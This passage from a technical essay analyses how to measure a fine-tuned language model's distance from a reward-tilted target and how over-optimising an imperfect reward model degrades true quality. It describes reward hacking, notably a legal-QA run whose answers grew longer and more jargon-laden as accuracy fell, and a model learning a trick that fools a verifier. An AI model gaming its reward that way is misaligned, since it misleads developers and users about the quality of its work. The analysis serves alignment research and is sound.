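The simplest case uses one draft and no copying, with the trained model as the sampler. The lower bound is the average log weight over the model's texts, and the upper bound is the average over the target's texts. These are 0.888 and 0.940 for the mild model, and −0.143 and 2.817 for the collapsed model. The distance between the bounds is the sum of the two KL divergences, which is 0.05 nats for the mild model and 2.96 for the collapsed one. With several drafts, the distance is at least the sum of the two KL divergences for the sampler's output.

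More drafts tighten the bounds. Ten drafts from the base model give average bounds of about 0.889 and 0.942, which put the mild model's reverse KL between 0.001 and 0.054 and the collapsed model's between 1.03 and 1.09. This is enough to identify the collapsed model but not to distinguish the mild model from a perfect one. The bounds also hold only on average. With one draft from the collapsed model, the exact sample is D in 30% of runs, and such a run gives an "upper bound" of −0.27, well below the true 0.916.

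Exact samples from the target are sometimes easy to get. For a hard filter, a developer can sample from the base model until a text passes. For a target that depends on a random label, Zhao and colleagues draw the text first and then the label. For example, a developer can generate a review with the base model and then draw a star rating from a classifier's probabilities for that review. If the rating is four stars, the review is an exact sample from the base model's reviews conditioned on four stars. But the developer can't choose the rating in advance, so sampling a review with a rare rating takes as many attempts as rejection sampling.

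Zhao and colleagues use these tools to evaluate both their own sampler and trained models. They report that the sampler is effective at drawing undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, writing reviews of varied sentiment and filling gaps in text. For fine-tuned models, they particularly recommend estimating the forward KL. PPO with a KL penalty already minimises the reverse KL, so a low value may only show that training worked as designed. A high forward KL shows that the model dropped part of the target.

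### Total variation distance and quasi-rejection sampling

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It runs from 0 to 1, so it stays finite even when the model never writes some of the target's texts. The mild model is 0.09 from the target, and the collapsed model is 0.67 from it. Go and colleagues used this distance as a training objective, and Khalifa and colleagues estimate it from the same weighted samples as the forward KL.

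Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, use these estimates to improve on a trained model as well as to measure it. Exact rejection sampling from a proposal q needs a constant at least as large as P(x)/q(x) for every text. Such a constant may be unknown, or so large that nearly every draw fails. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, lets the developer pick any constant b and works as follows:

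1. Draw a text x from the proposal q.
2. Accept it with probability P(x)/(b · q(x)), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The accepted texts have probabilities proportional to the smaller of P(x) and b · q(x). Eikema and colleagues call the constant b β, which is unrelated to the temperature. Texts whose ratio P(x)/q(x) is above b appear too rarely. The total variation distance from the target is at most the target probability of those texts, so it shrinks to zero as b grows, if q can produce every text in the target.

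The table uses the collapsed model as the proposal.

| b | Accepted draws | Share of D | Total variation distance | Upper bound on that distance | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.674 | 0.704 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 71.1% | 0.415 | 0.704 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 4.8% | 38.1% | 0.131 | 0.544 | 0.05 |
| 81.5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling from the target takes about 33 draws per accepted text when starting from the collapsed model, compared with 3 from the base model and 1.2 from the mild model. The collapsed model is therefore a worse starting point than the base model, even though it has the highest average reward of the three.

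The upper bound is loose because it counts the whole probability of every text above the limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses approximate rejection sampling with a divergence that counts only the part of the target lost when the weights are cut off. At b = 40 this divergence is 0.224, compared with 0.544 for the bound and 0.131 for the true distance. *disco* (2023), a software toolkit for distributional control that includes quasi-rejection sampling, describes a more general result, that raising b never increases any f-divergence from the target and that the developer can estimate each divergence for any b.

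In their first experiment with language models, Eikema and colleagues required GPT-2 texts to contain "Wikileaks". They compared three kinds of proposal: GPT-2, GPT-2 with a prompt such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:", and a model trained with Khalifa and colleagues' method. They estimated total variation distance using a million samples from each. Plain filtering of GPT-2's texts gave exact samples but accepted only about one in 10,000. The trained model was the best proposal, with very low distances at higher acceptance rates than plain filtering.

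The second experiment again used the biographies that must all be about scientists, half of them women. The trained model produced 69.0% scientists and 27.3% women. Keeping one draw in ten raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, and keeping one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%.

At one draw in ten, the estimated total variation distance was still 0.27. Based on the shares alone, the distance would be about 0.05, because women were 5.2 percentage points short of the goal. The rest must come from differences that the shares don't measure, within the groups or in combinations of the two features. A developer who checked only whether the model met its requirements would have missed most of the remaining error.

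Eikema and colleagues' estimates of the two distances are somewhat biased in any finite sample because the formulas divide by an estimate of Z, although the paper calls them unbiased. A larger problem arises when the proposal gives zero probability to some texts the target can produce. In a third experiment, they generated paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back, allowing only the 30 most likely tokens at each step. Any paraphrase that needs a less likely token can never be sampled, so the estimated distance can approach zero while the true distance does not. For one of the three sentences they report, the estimate was near zero at the strictest setting, but this shows closeness only to the part of the target that the translation system can generate.

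### Reward and KL from the base model

Developers often use measures that are easier to compute. For each of four such measures, the table gives a model of the example texts that scores well without matching the β = 1 target.

| Measure | Model | Model's score | Target's score | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Always writes D | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| KL from the base model | Writes A 73% of the time, with B, C and D in their base proportions | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
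| Perplexity under the base model | Always writes A | 2.5 | 4.8 | 1.83 |
| KL from a stronger model, taken here to write like the base model | The base model | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A higher mean reward indicates progress only up to the target's mean reward, which a developer can estimate by weighting base-model samples. Even a model that matches this mean can differ from the target. For example, the mixture of B and D from the section on distributional control has the right mean but is 0.736 nats from the target.

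KL from the base model measures how far a model has moved, but not in which direction. The model in the second row has moved the same distance as the target, but towards the worst text. Khalifa and colleagues argue that this KL also reflects diversity, because a model that repeats a few texts usually has a high KL. A high KL is therefore a useful warning sign, but a strict filter has one too. In the scientist experiment, the base model writes about women scientists 0.14% of the time and about any scientist 1.8% of the time, so the target is about 4.6 nats from it. Eikema and colleagues found that, as the acceptance rate fell, the KL from the base model rose steeply, then declined gradually and settled. A lower KL could therefore mean that the sampler was either closer to the target or further from it.

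Plotting reward against KL from the base model is much more informative. The reverse KL to the target equals the KL from the base model, minus the mean reward divided by β, plus log Z. With reward on the vertical axis, models with equal reverse KL therefore lie on a straight line of slope β. A developer who knows Z and β can read the distance from the plot.

Many comparisons instead show only which method reaches the highest reward at each KL. The best possible curve consists of the tilted targets for all temperatures, so a model can be on the curve but at the wrong temperature. The β = 0.5 target is on the curve but 0.19 nats from the β = 1 target, and the β = 0.1 target, which writes D almost every time, is 1.22 nats away. Small omissions also barely show in these comparisons. A model that never writes a text that has 1% of the target's probability, and otherwise matches the target, has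 a reverse KL of 0.01 nats but an infinite forward KL.

### Perplexity, repetition and stronger models

Perplexity under the base model measures how typical a model's texts are of the base model. In the table it is the exponential of the average of −log π0(x) over whole texts. Always writing A gives the lowest possible value, because A is the base model's most probable text. The target has a higher perplexity because it shifts probability towards D, which the base model rarely writes.

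The same limitation appears in the Lean experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues. For a single problem, they drew 16 solutions from each model and computed the perplexity of each solution under the base model. The values were low and very similar across models, even though the GRPO model had produced the same solution 16 times. This supports their claim that training favours proofs that were already likely under the base model, but it doesn't show how many of those proofs each trained model still produces. The perplexity of target samples under the trained model would rise if the model stopped producing some of them, because the logarithm of that perplexity differs from the forward KL only by a constant.

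Two other common measures count repeated phrases. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams, or runs of n words, within one text that are different from each other. Self-BLEU measures how many n-grams the texts in a sample share. Distinct-1 cannot detect a model that keeps producing the same text if that text repeats no words. For example, one of the collapsed GPT-2 models kept producing "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", in which no word occurs twice. Self-BLEU detects this failure, so Khalifa and colleagues added it.

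Neither measure takes the target into account. If the goal is very positive text, a model that writes 10,000 different angry reviews gets as good a Self-BLEU score as one that writes 10,000 different kind ones, and random strings of words score better than both. The model closest to the target also doesn't always have the lowest Self-BLEU. If every text has to contain a certain phrase, texts from the target overlap more than texts from the base model, so a model with less overlap than the target is probably breaking the requirement. It would be fairer to compare a model's Self-BLEU with that of exact or nearly exact samples from the target.

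The last row of the table represents the KL from GPT-3, which the 2023 comparison of pretraining objectives used to measure capability. If the stronger model has the same faults as the base model, a copy of it gets a perfect score of zero, while a model that matches the target scores 0.22 nats because it corrects those faults. This measure can show that training has damaged a model's general ability, but it doesn't measure fit, because the stronger model is not the target.

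Precision and coverage, the measures from the Lean experiments, also don't capture every difference between a model and its target. If a problem has two equally likely correct proofs, a model that always writes the same one has perfect precision and coverage, but its forward KL to the filtered target is infinite.

### Measurements on larger models

Khalifa et al. and Eikema et al. estimated divergences for GPT-2 models. The Lean study by Kruszewski et al. is much closer to current practice, with a 7-billion-parameter model and an explicit target. It reports precision, coverage, perplexity, and the variety of proof steps and lemmas.

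The study's training method estimates Z, but four answers per problem are too few to measure the model's distance from its target. If only one of the four is correct, the estimated ratio of its target probability to its model probability is 4, even if the true ratio is 1,000. If none is correct, the estimate of Z is zero, and the method replaces it with a minimum of 0.0001.

We can still estimate part of the forward KL from the published precision figures. Kim and colleagues show that the forward KL to a filtered target is the sum of −log(precision) and a term that measures how the model's proportions among the correct answers differ from the target's. On a problem where a model is right 70% of the time, the first term is 0.36 nats, and at 62% it is 0.48. GRPO averaged 70.0% precision and α-DPG with α = 0.25 averaged 62.0%, so GRPO probably does better on the first term. Lost proofs increase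 the second term, which precision doesn't measure.

A developer could estimate both terms together with one pass of each model over existing text. The base model is right in 55.3% of its attempts, so 256 of its answers to a typical problem include about 140 correct ones, which are exact samples from the filtered target. The forward KL is the average of log(π0(x)/πθ(x)) over these samples, minus log Z, where Z is the share of answers that were correct. The estimate would be harder for the problems where coverage matters most, because if the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about a quarter of 256-answer sets would contain a correct answer.

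Outside researchers can't do this calculation for most leading commercial models, because full log-probabilities are generally unavailable for models that users reach only through an API, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Monte Carlo*). They can still estimate Z, because the average of exp(r(x)/β) needs only samples and their rewards. But computing the KL divergences of a fine-tuned model also requires its probabilities and the base model's for the same text.

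Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling from the tilted target with sequential Monte Carlo instead of training the language model. They carry out several runs of an agent in parallel, and a small separate network predicts each run's future reward. The base model's probabilities cancel from the weights, so the method works through an API. With enough runs, the distribution of a run drawn in proportion to the final weights approaches the target. On three simulated tasks (online shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting), the method outperformed prompting, and with enough computation it also outperformed GRPO.

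Success on the tasks is not evidence that the agents matched the tilted distribution. The value network learns to predict the average future reward, but an exact sampler needs the logarithm of the average multiplier, which also depends on how much the reward varies. In practice, the method may also keep only the run with the highest reward, which is sensible for completing a task but discards the proportions the weights were meant to preserve.

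## When the reward that defines the target is wrong

A model can match its tilted target exactly, with a KL divergence of zero in both directions, and still write bad texts, because the reward that defines the target may be wrong. Suppose the measured reward r(x) is the text's true quality q(x) plus an error e(x). The tilt then multiplies the text's base probability by

exp(r(x)/β) = exp(q(x)/β) · exp(e(x)/β).

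A text that the reward overrates by one point gains exactly as much as a text that is one point better.

For example, suppose the rewards of the four example texts are correct, and add a fifth text, F, which the base model writes once in 10,000 samples, with that probability taken from A. F's true quality is −1, lower than that of the other four, but the reward model gives it 5.

| Target | Share of F | Mean measured reward | Mean true quality | KL from the base, in nats |
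|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.6% | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.65 | 4.3% | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.5 | 18.7% | 2.18 | 1.06 | 1.90 |
| β = 0.4 | 55.7% | 3.53 | 0.19 | 4.95 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.3% | 4.98 | −0.98 | 9.12 |

The measured reward rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks near β = 0.65 and ends far below where it started. F starts out 1,000 times less likely than D, but its reward is 3 points higher, so it overtakes D once e^(3/β) exceeds 1,000, which happens at β = 0.43. Making F rarer only delays this. If the base model wrote F once in a million samples, F would overtake D at β = 0.26.

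### Errors that are independent of quality

Errors in the reward do much less harm if they are independent of quality under the base model. The average quality under the target is then a ratio with the same error factor in the numerator and denominator, so the factor cancels. The average quality is therefore the same as if the developer had tilted on true quality at the same β.

The errors still add to the KL divergence. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, only half of the gain in measured reward is real, and the target gains 71% as much quality as an error-free reward would give at the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split and calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Errors of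 this kind can reduce the gain in quality, but they can't make quality fall as the tilt gets stronger. In the example, quality falls because one bad text has all of the error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The cancellation also needs the average of exp(e(x)/β) to be finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where this average is infinite. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are not.

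The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some distribution has a mean reward as high as you like and a KL from the base as small as you like. The proof constructs one by raising the probability of rewards above a large threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% brings the mean to about 16.5, with a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same mean with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the chance is instead e^(−t), an exponential tail, each change adds about 10 to the mean and gives a KL of about 10 nats.

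A second theorem shows that when the reward is light-tailed, bounding the KL also bounds the mean reward. A third extends the first to language models, provided that the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the three theorems imply that when quality is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet have no better quality. This can happen even if the errors are not independent of quality.

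Kwa and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the mean quality of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero. This reassuring result requires both independence and tails thinner than any exponential. Their definition of light-tailed includes exponential tails, but with such a tail the optimum stops existing below some β.

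Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) under the base model, so whether it is finite depends on the tail of the reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every temperature β. The tilted target then does not exist, and the KL-penalised objective has no maximum because its upper limit, β log Z, is also infinite.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding results for best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit. The first three rows assume that errors are independent of quality.

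| Errors | Z | Quality of best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Finite at every β | Approaches the highest possible quality |
| Exponential tails of scale s | Finite only when β is above s | Levels off |
| Power-law tails | Infinite at every β | Returns to the base model's mean |
| Normal, with a spread that depends on quality | Finite at every β | Ends at the quality where errors vary most |

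In the second row, best-of-n levels off at exactly the mean quality of a target tilted on true quality at β = s, so more samples can't select for quality more strongly than that tilt does. In the third row, a very high score is almost always due to a large error, so it carries no information about quality. In the fourth row, if the worst texts have the widest errors, the top scores come mostly from those texts, and best-of-n ends up with lower quality than a random sample even though the errors are normal.

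Texts of limited length form a finite set, so for a real language model every reward is bounded, Z is finite and the target exists. But a sample can still badly underestimate Z. The base model produces F about once in 10,000 texts, yet F supplies 99.3% of Z at β = 0.25. A developer who draws 1,000 base-model samples has a 90% chance of missing F, and would then estimate Z at about 326 when the true value is 48,842. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for best-of-n, where a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores hardly affects the result until n is around 1/δ.

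### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

The evidence so far suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with the larger reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger reward model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

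Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores as highly as possible. The best one scored only 2.24, and the chat model would almost never write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of mean reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially to test their theory. I would not rely heavily on this, though, because both groups measured rewards and not errors, on a handful of models, and a search that covers a tiny part of the space can't rule out a much higher score elsewhere. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also points out that rare, extreme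 scores can dominate the reweighting even when the reward is bounded, and it measures the shape of the tail separately for each prompt.

 

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the damage done by optimising an imperfect reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and called its scores the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with these scores and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

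The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n returns to zero at 4 times the KL where it peaked, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the KL where it peaked.

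Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same progress, and its gold reward began to fall only at a higher KL. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. Best-of-n stays close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, so much of the KL in reinforcement learning probably comes from changes unrelated to the reward.

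At a given KL, the explicit KL penalty raised only the proxy reward, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Light tails and falling gold rewards are hard to reconcile if errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent, and that texts with high errors tend to have features people dislike. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the fall to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to some length. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which large errors coincide with poor quality, so that optimising the proxy drives the true goal to zero.

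### Later replications and disputes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, had a similar error, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right.

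How far a developer can safely go also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. After training on M comparisons, no model at a KL of K from the base can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K passes the logarithm, extra divergence can't help. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats to the useful budget.

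Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and applied both best-of-n and an exponential tilt to them. Under both methods, the peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. They did not train a policy, and responses much rarer than 1 in 8,192 mostly did not appear in the samples, so the experiment could not have detected a text like F, which has a probability of one in a million.

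Gui and colleagues found that selection does harm less often than these curves suggest. They used 13 reward models to score public data with 32 responses per prompt on five tasks, giving 65 combinations of model and task. The top eighth of responses by score contained fewer correct answers than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, selection reduced correctness from the second sample on, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. A budget of 32 samples is small, though, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

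A small KL is no guarantee of safety either. *Better Call Reward* describes a reinforcement learning run on legal questions.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that is a per-token average, as training software often reports, a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats from the starting model, a substantial shift. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 points.

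### Stopping short of the target

Suppose a developer in the five-text example sets β = 0.25, trains, and stops when the model matches the β = 0.65 target. The model's reverse KL to the β = 0.25 target is 5.4 nats, against 8.0 for the untrained model, so by that measure training has covered only a third of the distance. The model's mean quality is 1.26, and every further step towards the β = 0.25 target lowers it, until it reaches −0.98 at a perfect match.

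Closeness to the target is still meaningful. When each update is exact, stopping early is equivalent to choosing a larger β, so the stopped model perfectly matches a milder target. The problem is the choice of target, not how well training approximates it. The developer can't detect this problem from the measured reward, which improves throughout, and so needs other evidence of quality, such as human ratings or a verifier, to choose β. Real reinforcement learning may also leave the path of tilted targets, as its high use of KL in Gao and colleagues' runs suggests, and then stopping early gives a model that matches no tilted target.

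*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a bound for soft best-of-n. A stronger tilt raises both the achievable true reward and the loss from using an imperfect reward model, so for a given n an intermediate strength is best.

Gui and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for best-of-n. They use half of a set of labelled responses to check whether quality falls among the top-scored ones and, if so, to choose a smaller n. They then test the choice on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised correctness by 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller n would help almost as well as their own measure.

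Developers can also collect fresh comparisons from the improved model and retrain the reward model on them, which lets them optimize further before quality falls. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b · d · log k to the final gold reward, assuming the constants in their formula stay the same and d adds up across rounds.

### Filters and other bounded tilts

The exponential tilt gives the highest measured reward for its KL, which also makes it fragile. The table compares four ways of using the same faulty reward on the five texts. Each gives a distribution about 2.30 nats from the base model.

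| Method | Share of F | Mean measured reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.479 | 23.8% | 2.38 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.64% | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Rényi penalty | 0.40% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| Filter, reward of at least 2 | 0.10% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A hard filter here multiplies the probability of every accepted text by about 10, which is one over the acceptance rate. F's probability can't rise by more than that factor, however large F's error is. Best-of-64 can't multiply any text's probability by more than 64.

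The Rényi penalty replaces KL with a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Zhang and colleagues show that, for the version used here, the best distribution weights each text in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold (1 in the table). They tested such penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The contrast was similar when they trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

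Capping the reward at 2 also works, leaving F with only 0.09% of the target even at β = 0.25. Kwa and colleagues caution that a cap can itself misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

How well the filter protects depends on its threshold. If the threshold is above 2, only F passes, and every text the model writes is bad. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward's errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the texts that pass approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises.

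A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no threshold to raise, and its mistakes resemble those of the classifiers that filter a corpus. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong answers. About 8% of the filtered target is then wrong, and a model that matches the target is wrong equally often. A model that collapses may do much worse, because a trick that fools the verifier on many problems always earns the full reward and can be easier to learn than solving the problems. With this kind of reward, staying close to the target limits the damage, because the trick makes up no more of the target than it did of the base model's accepted answers.
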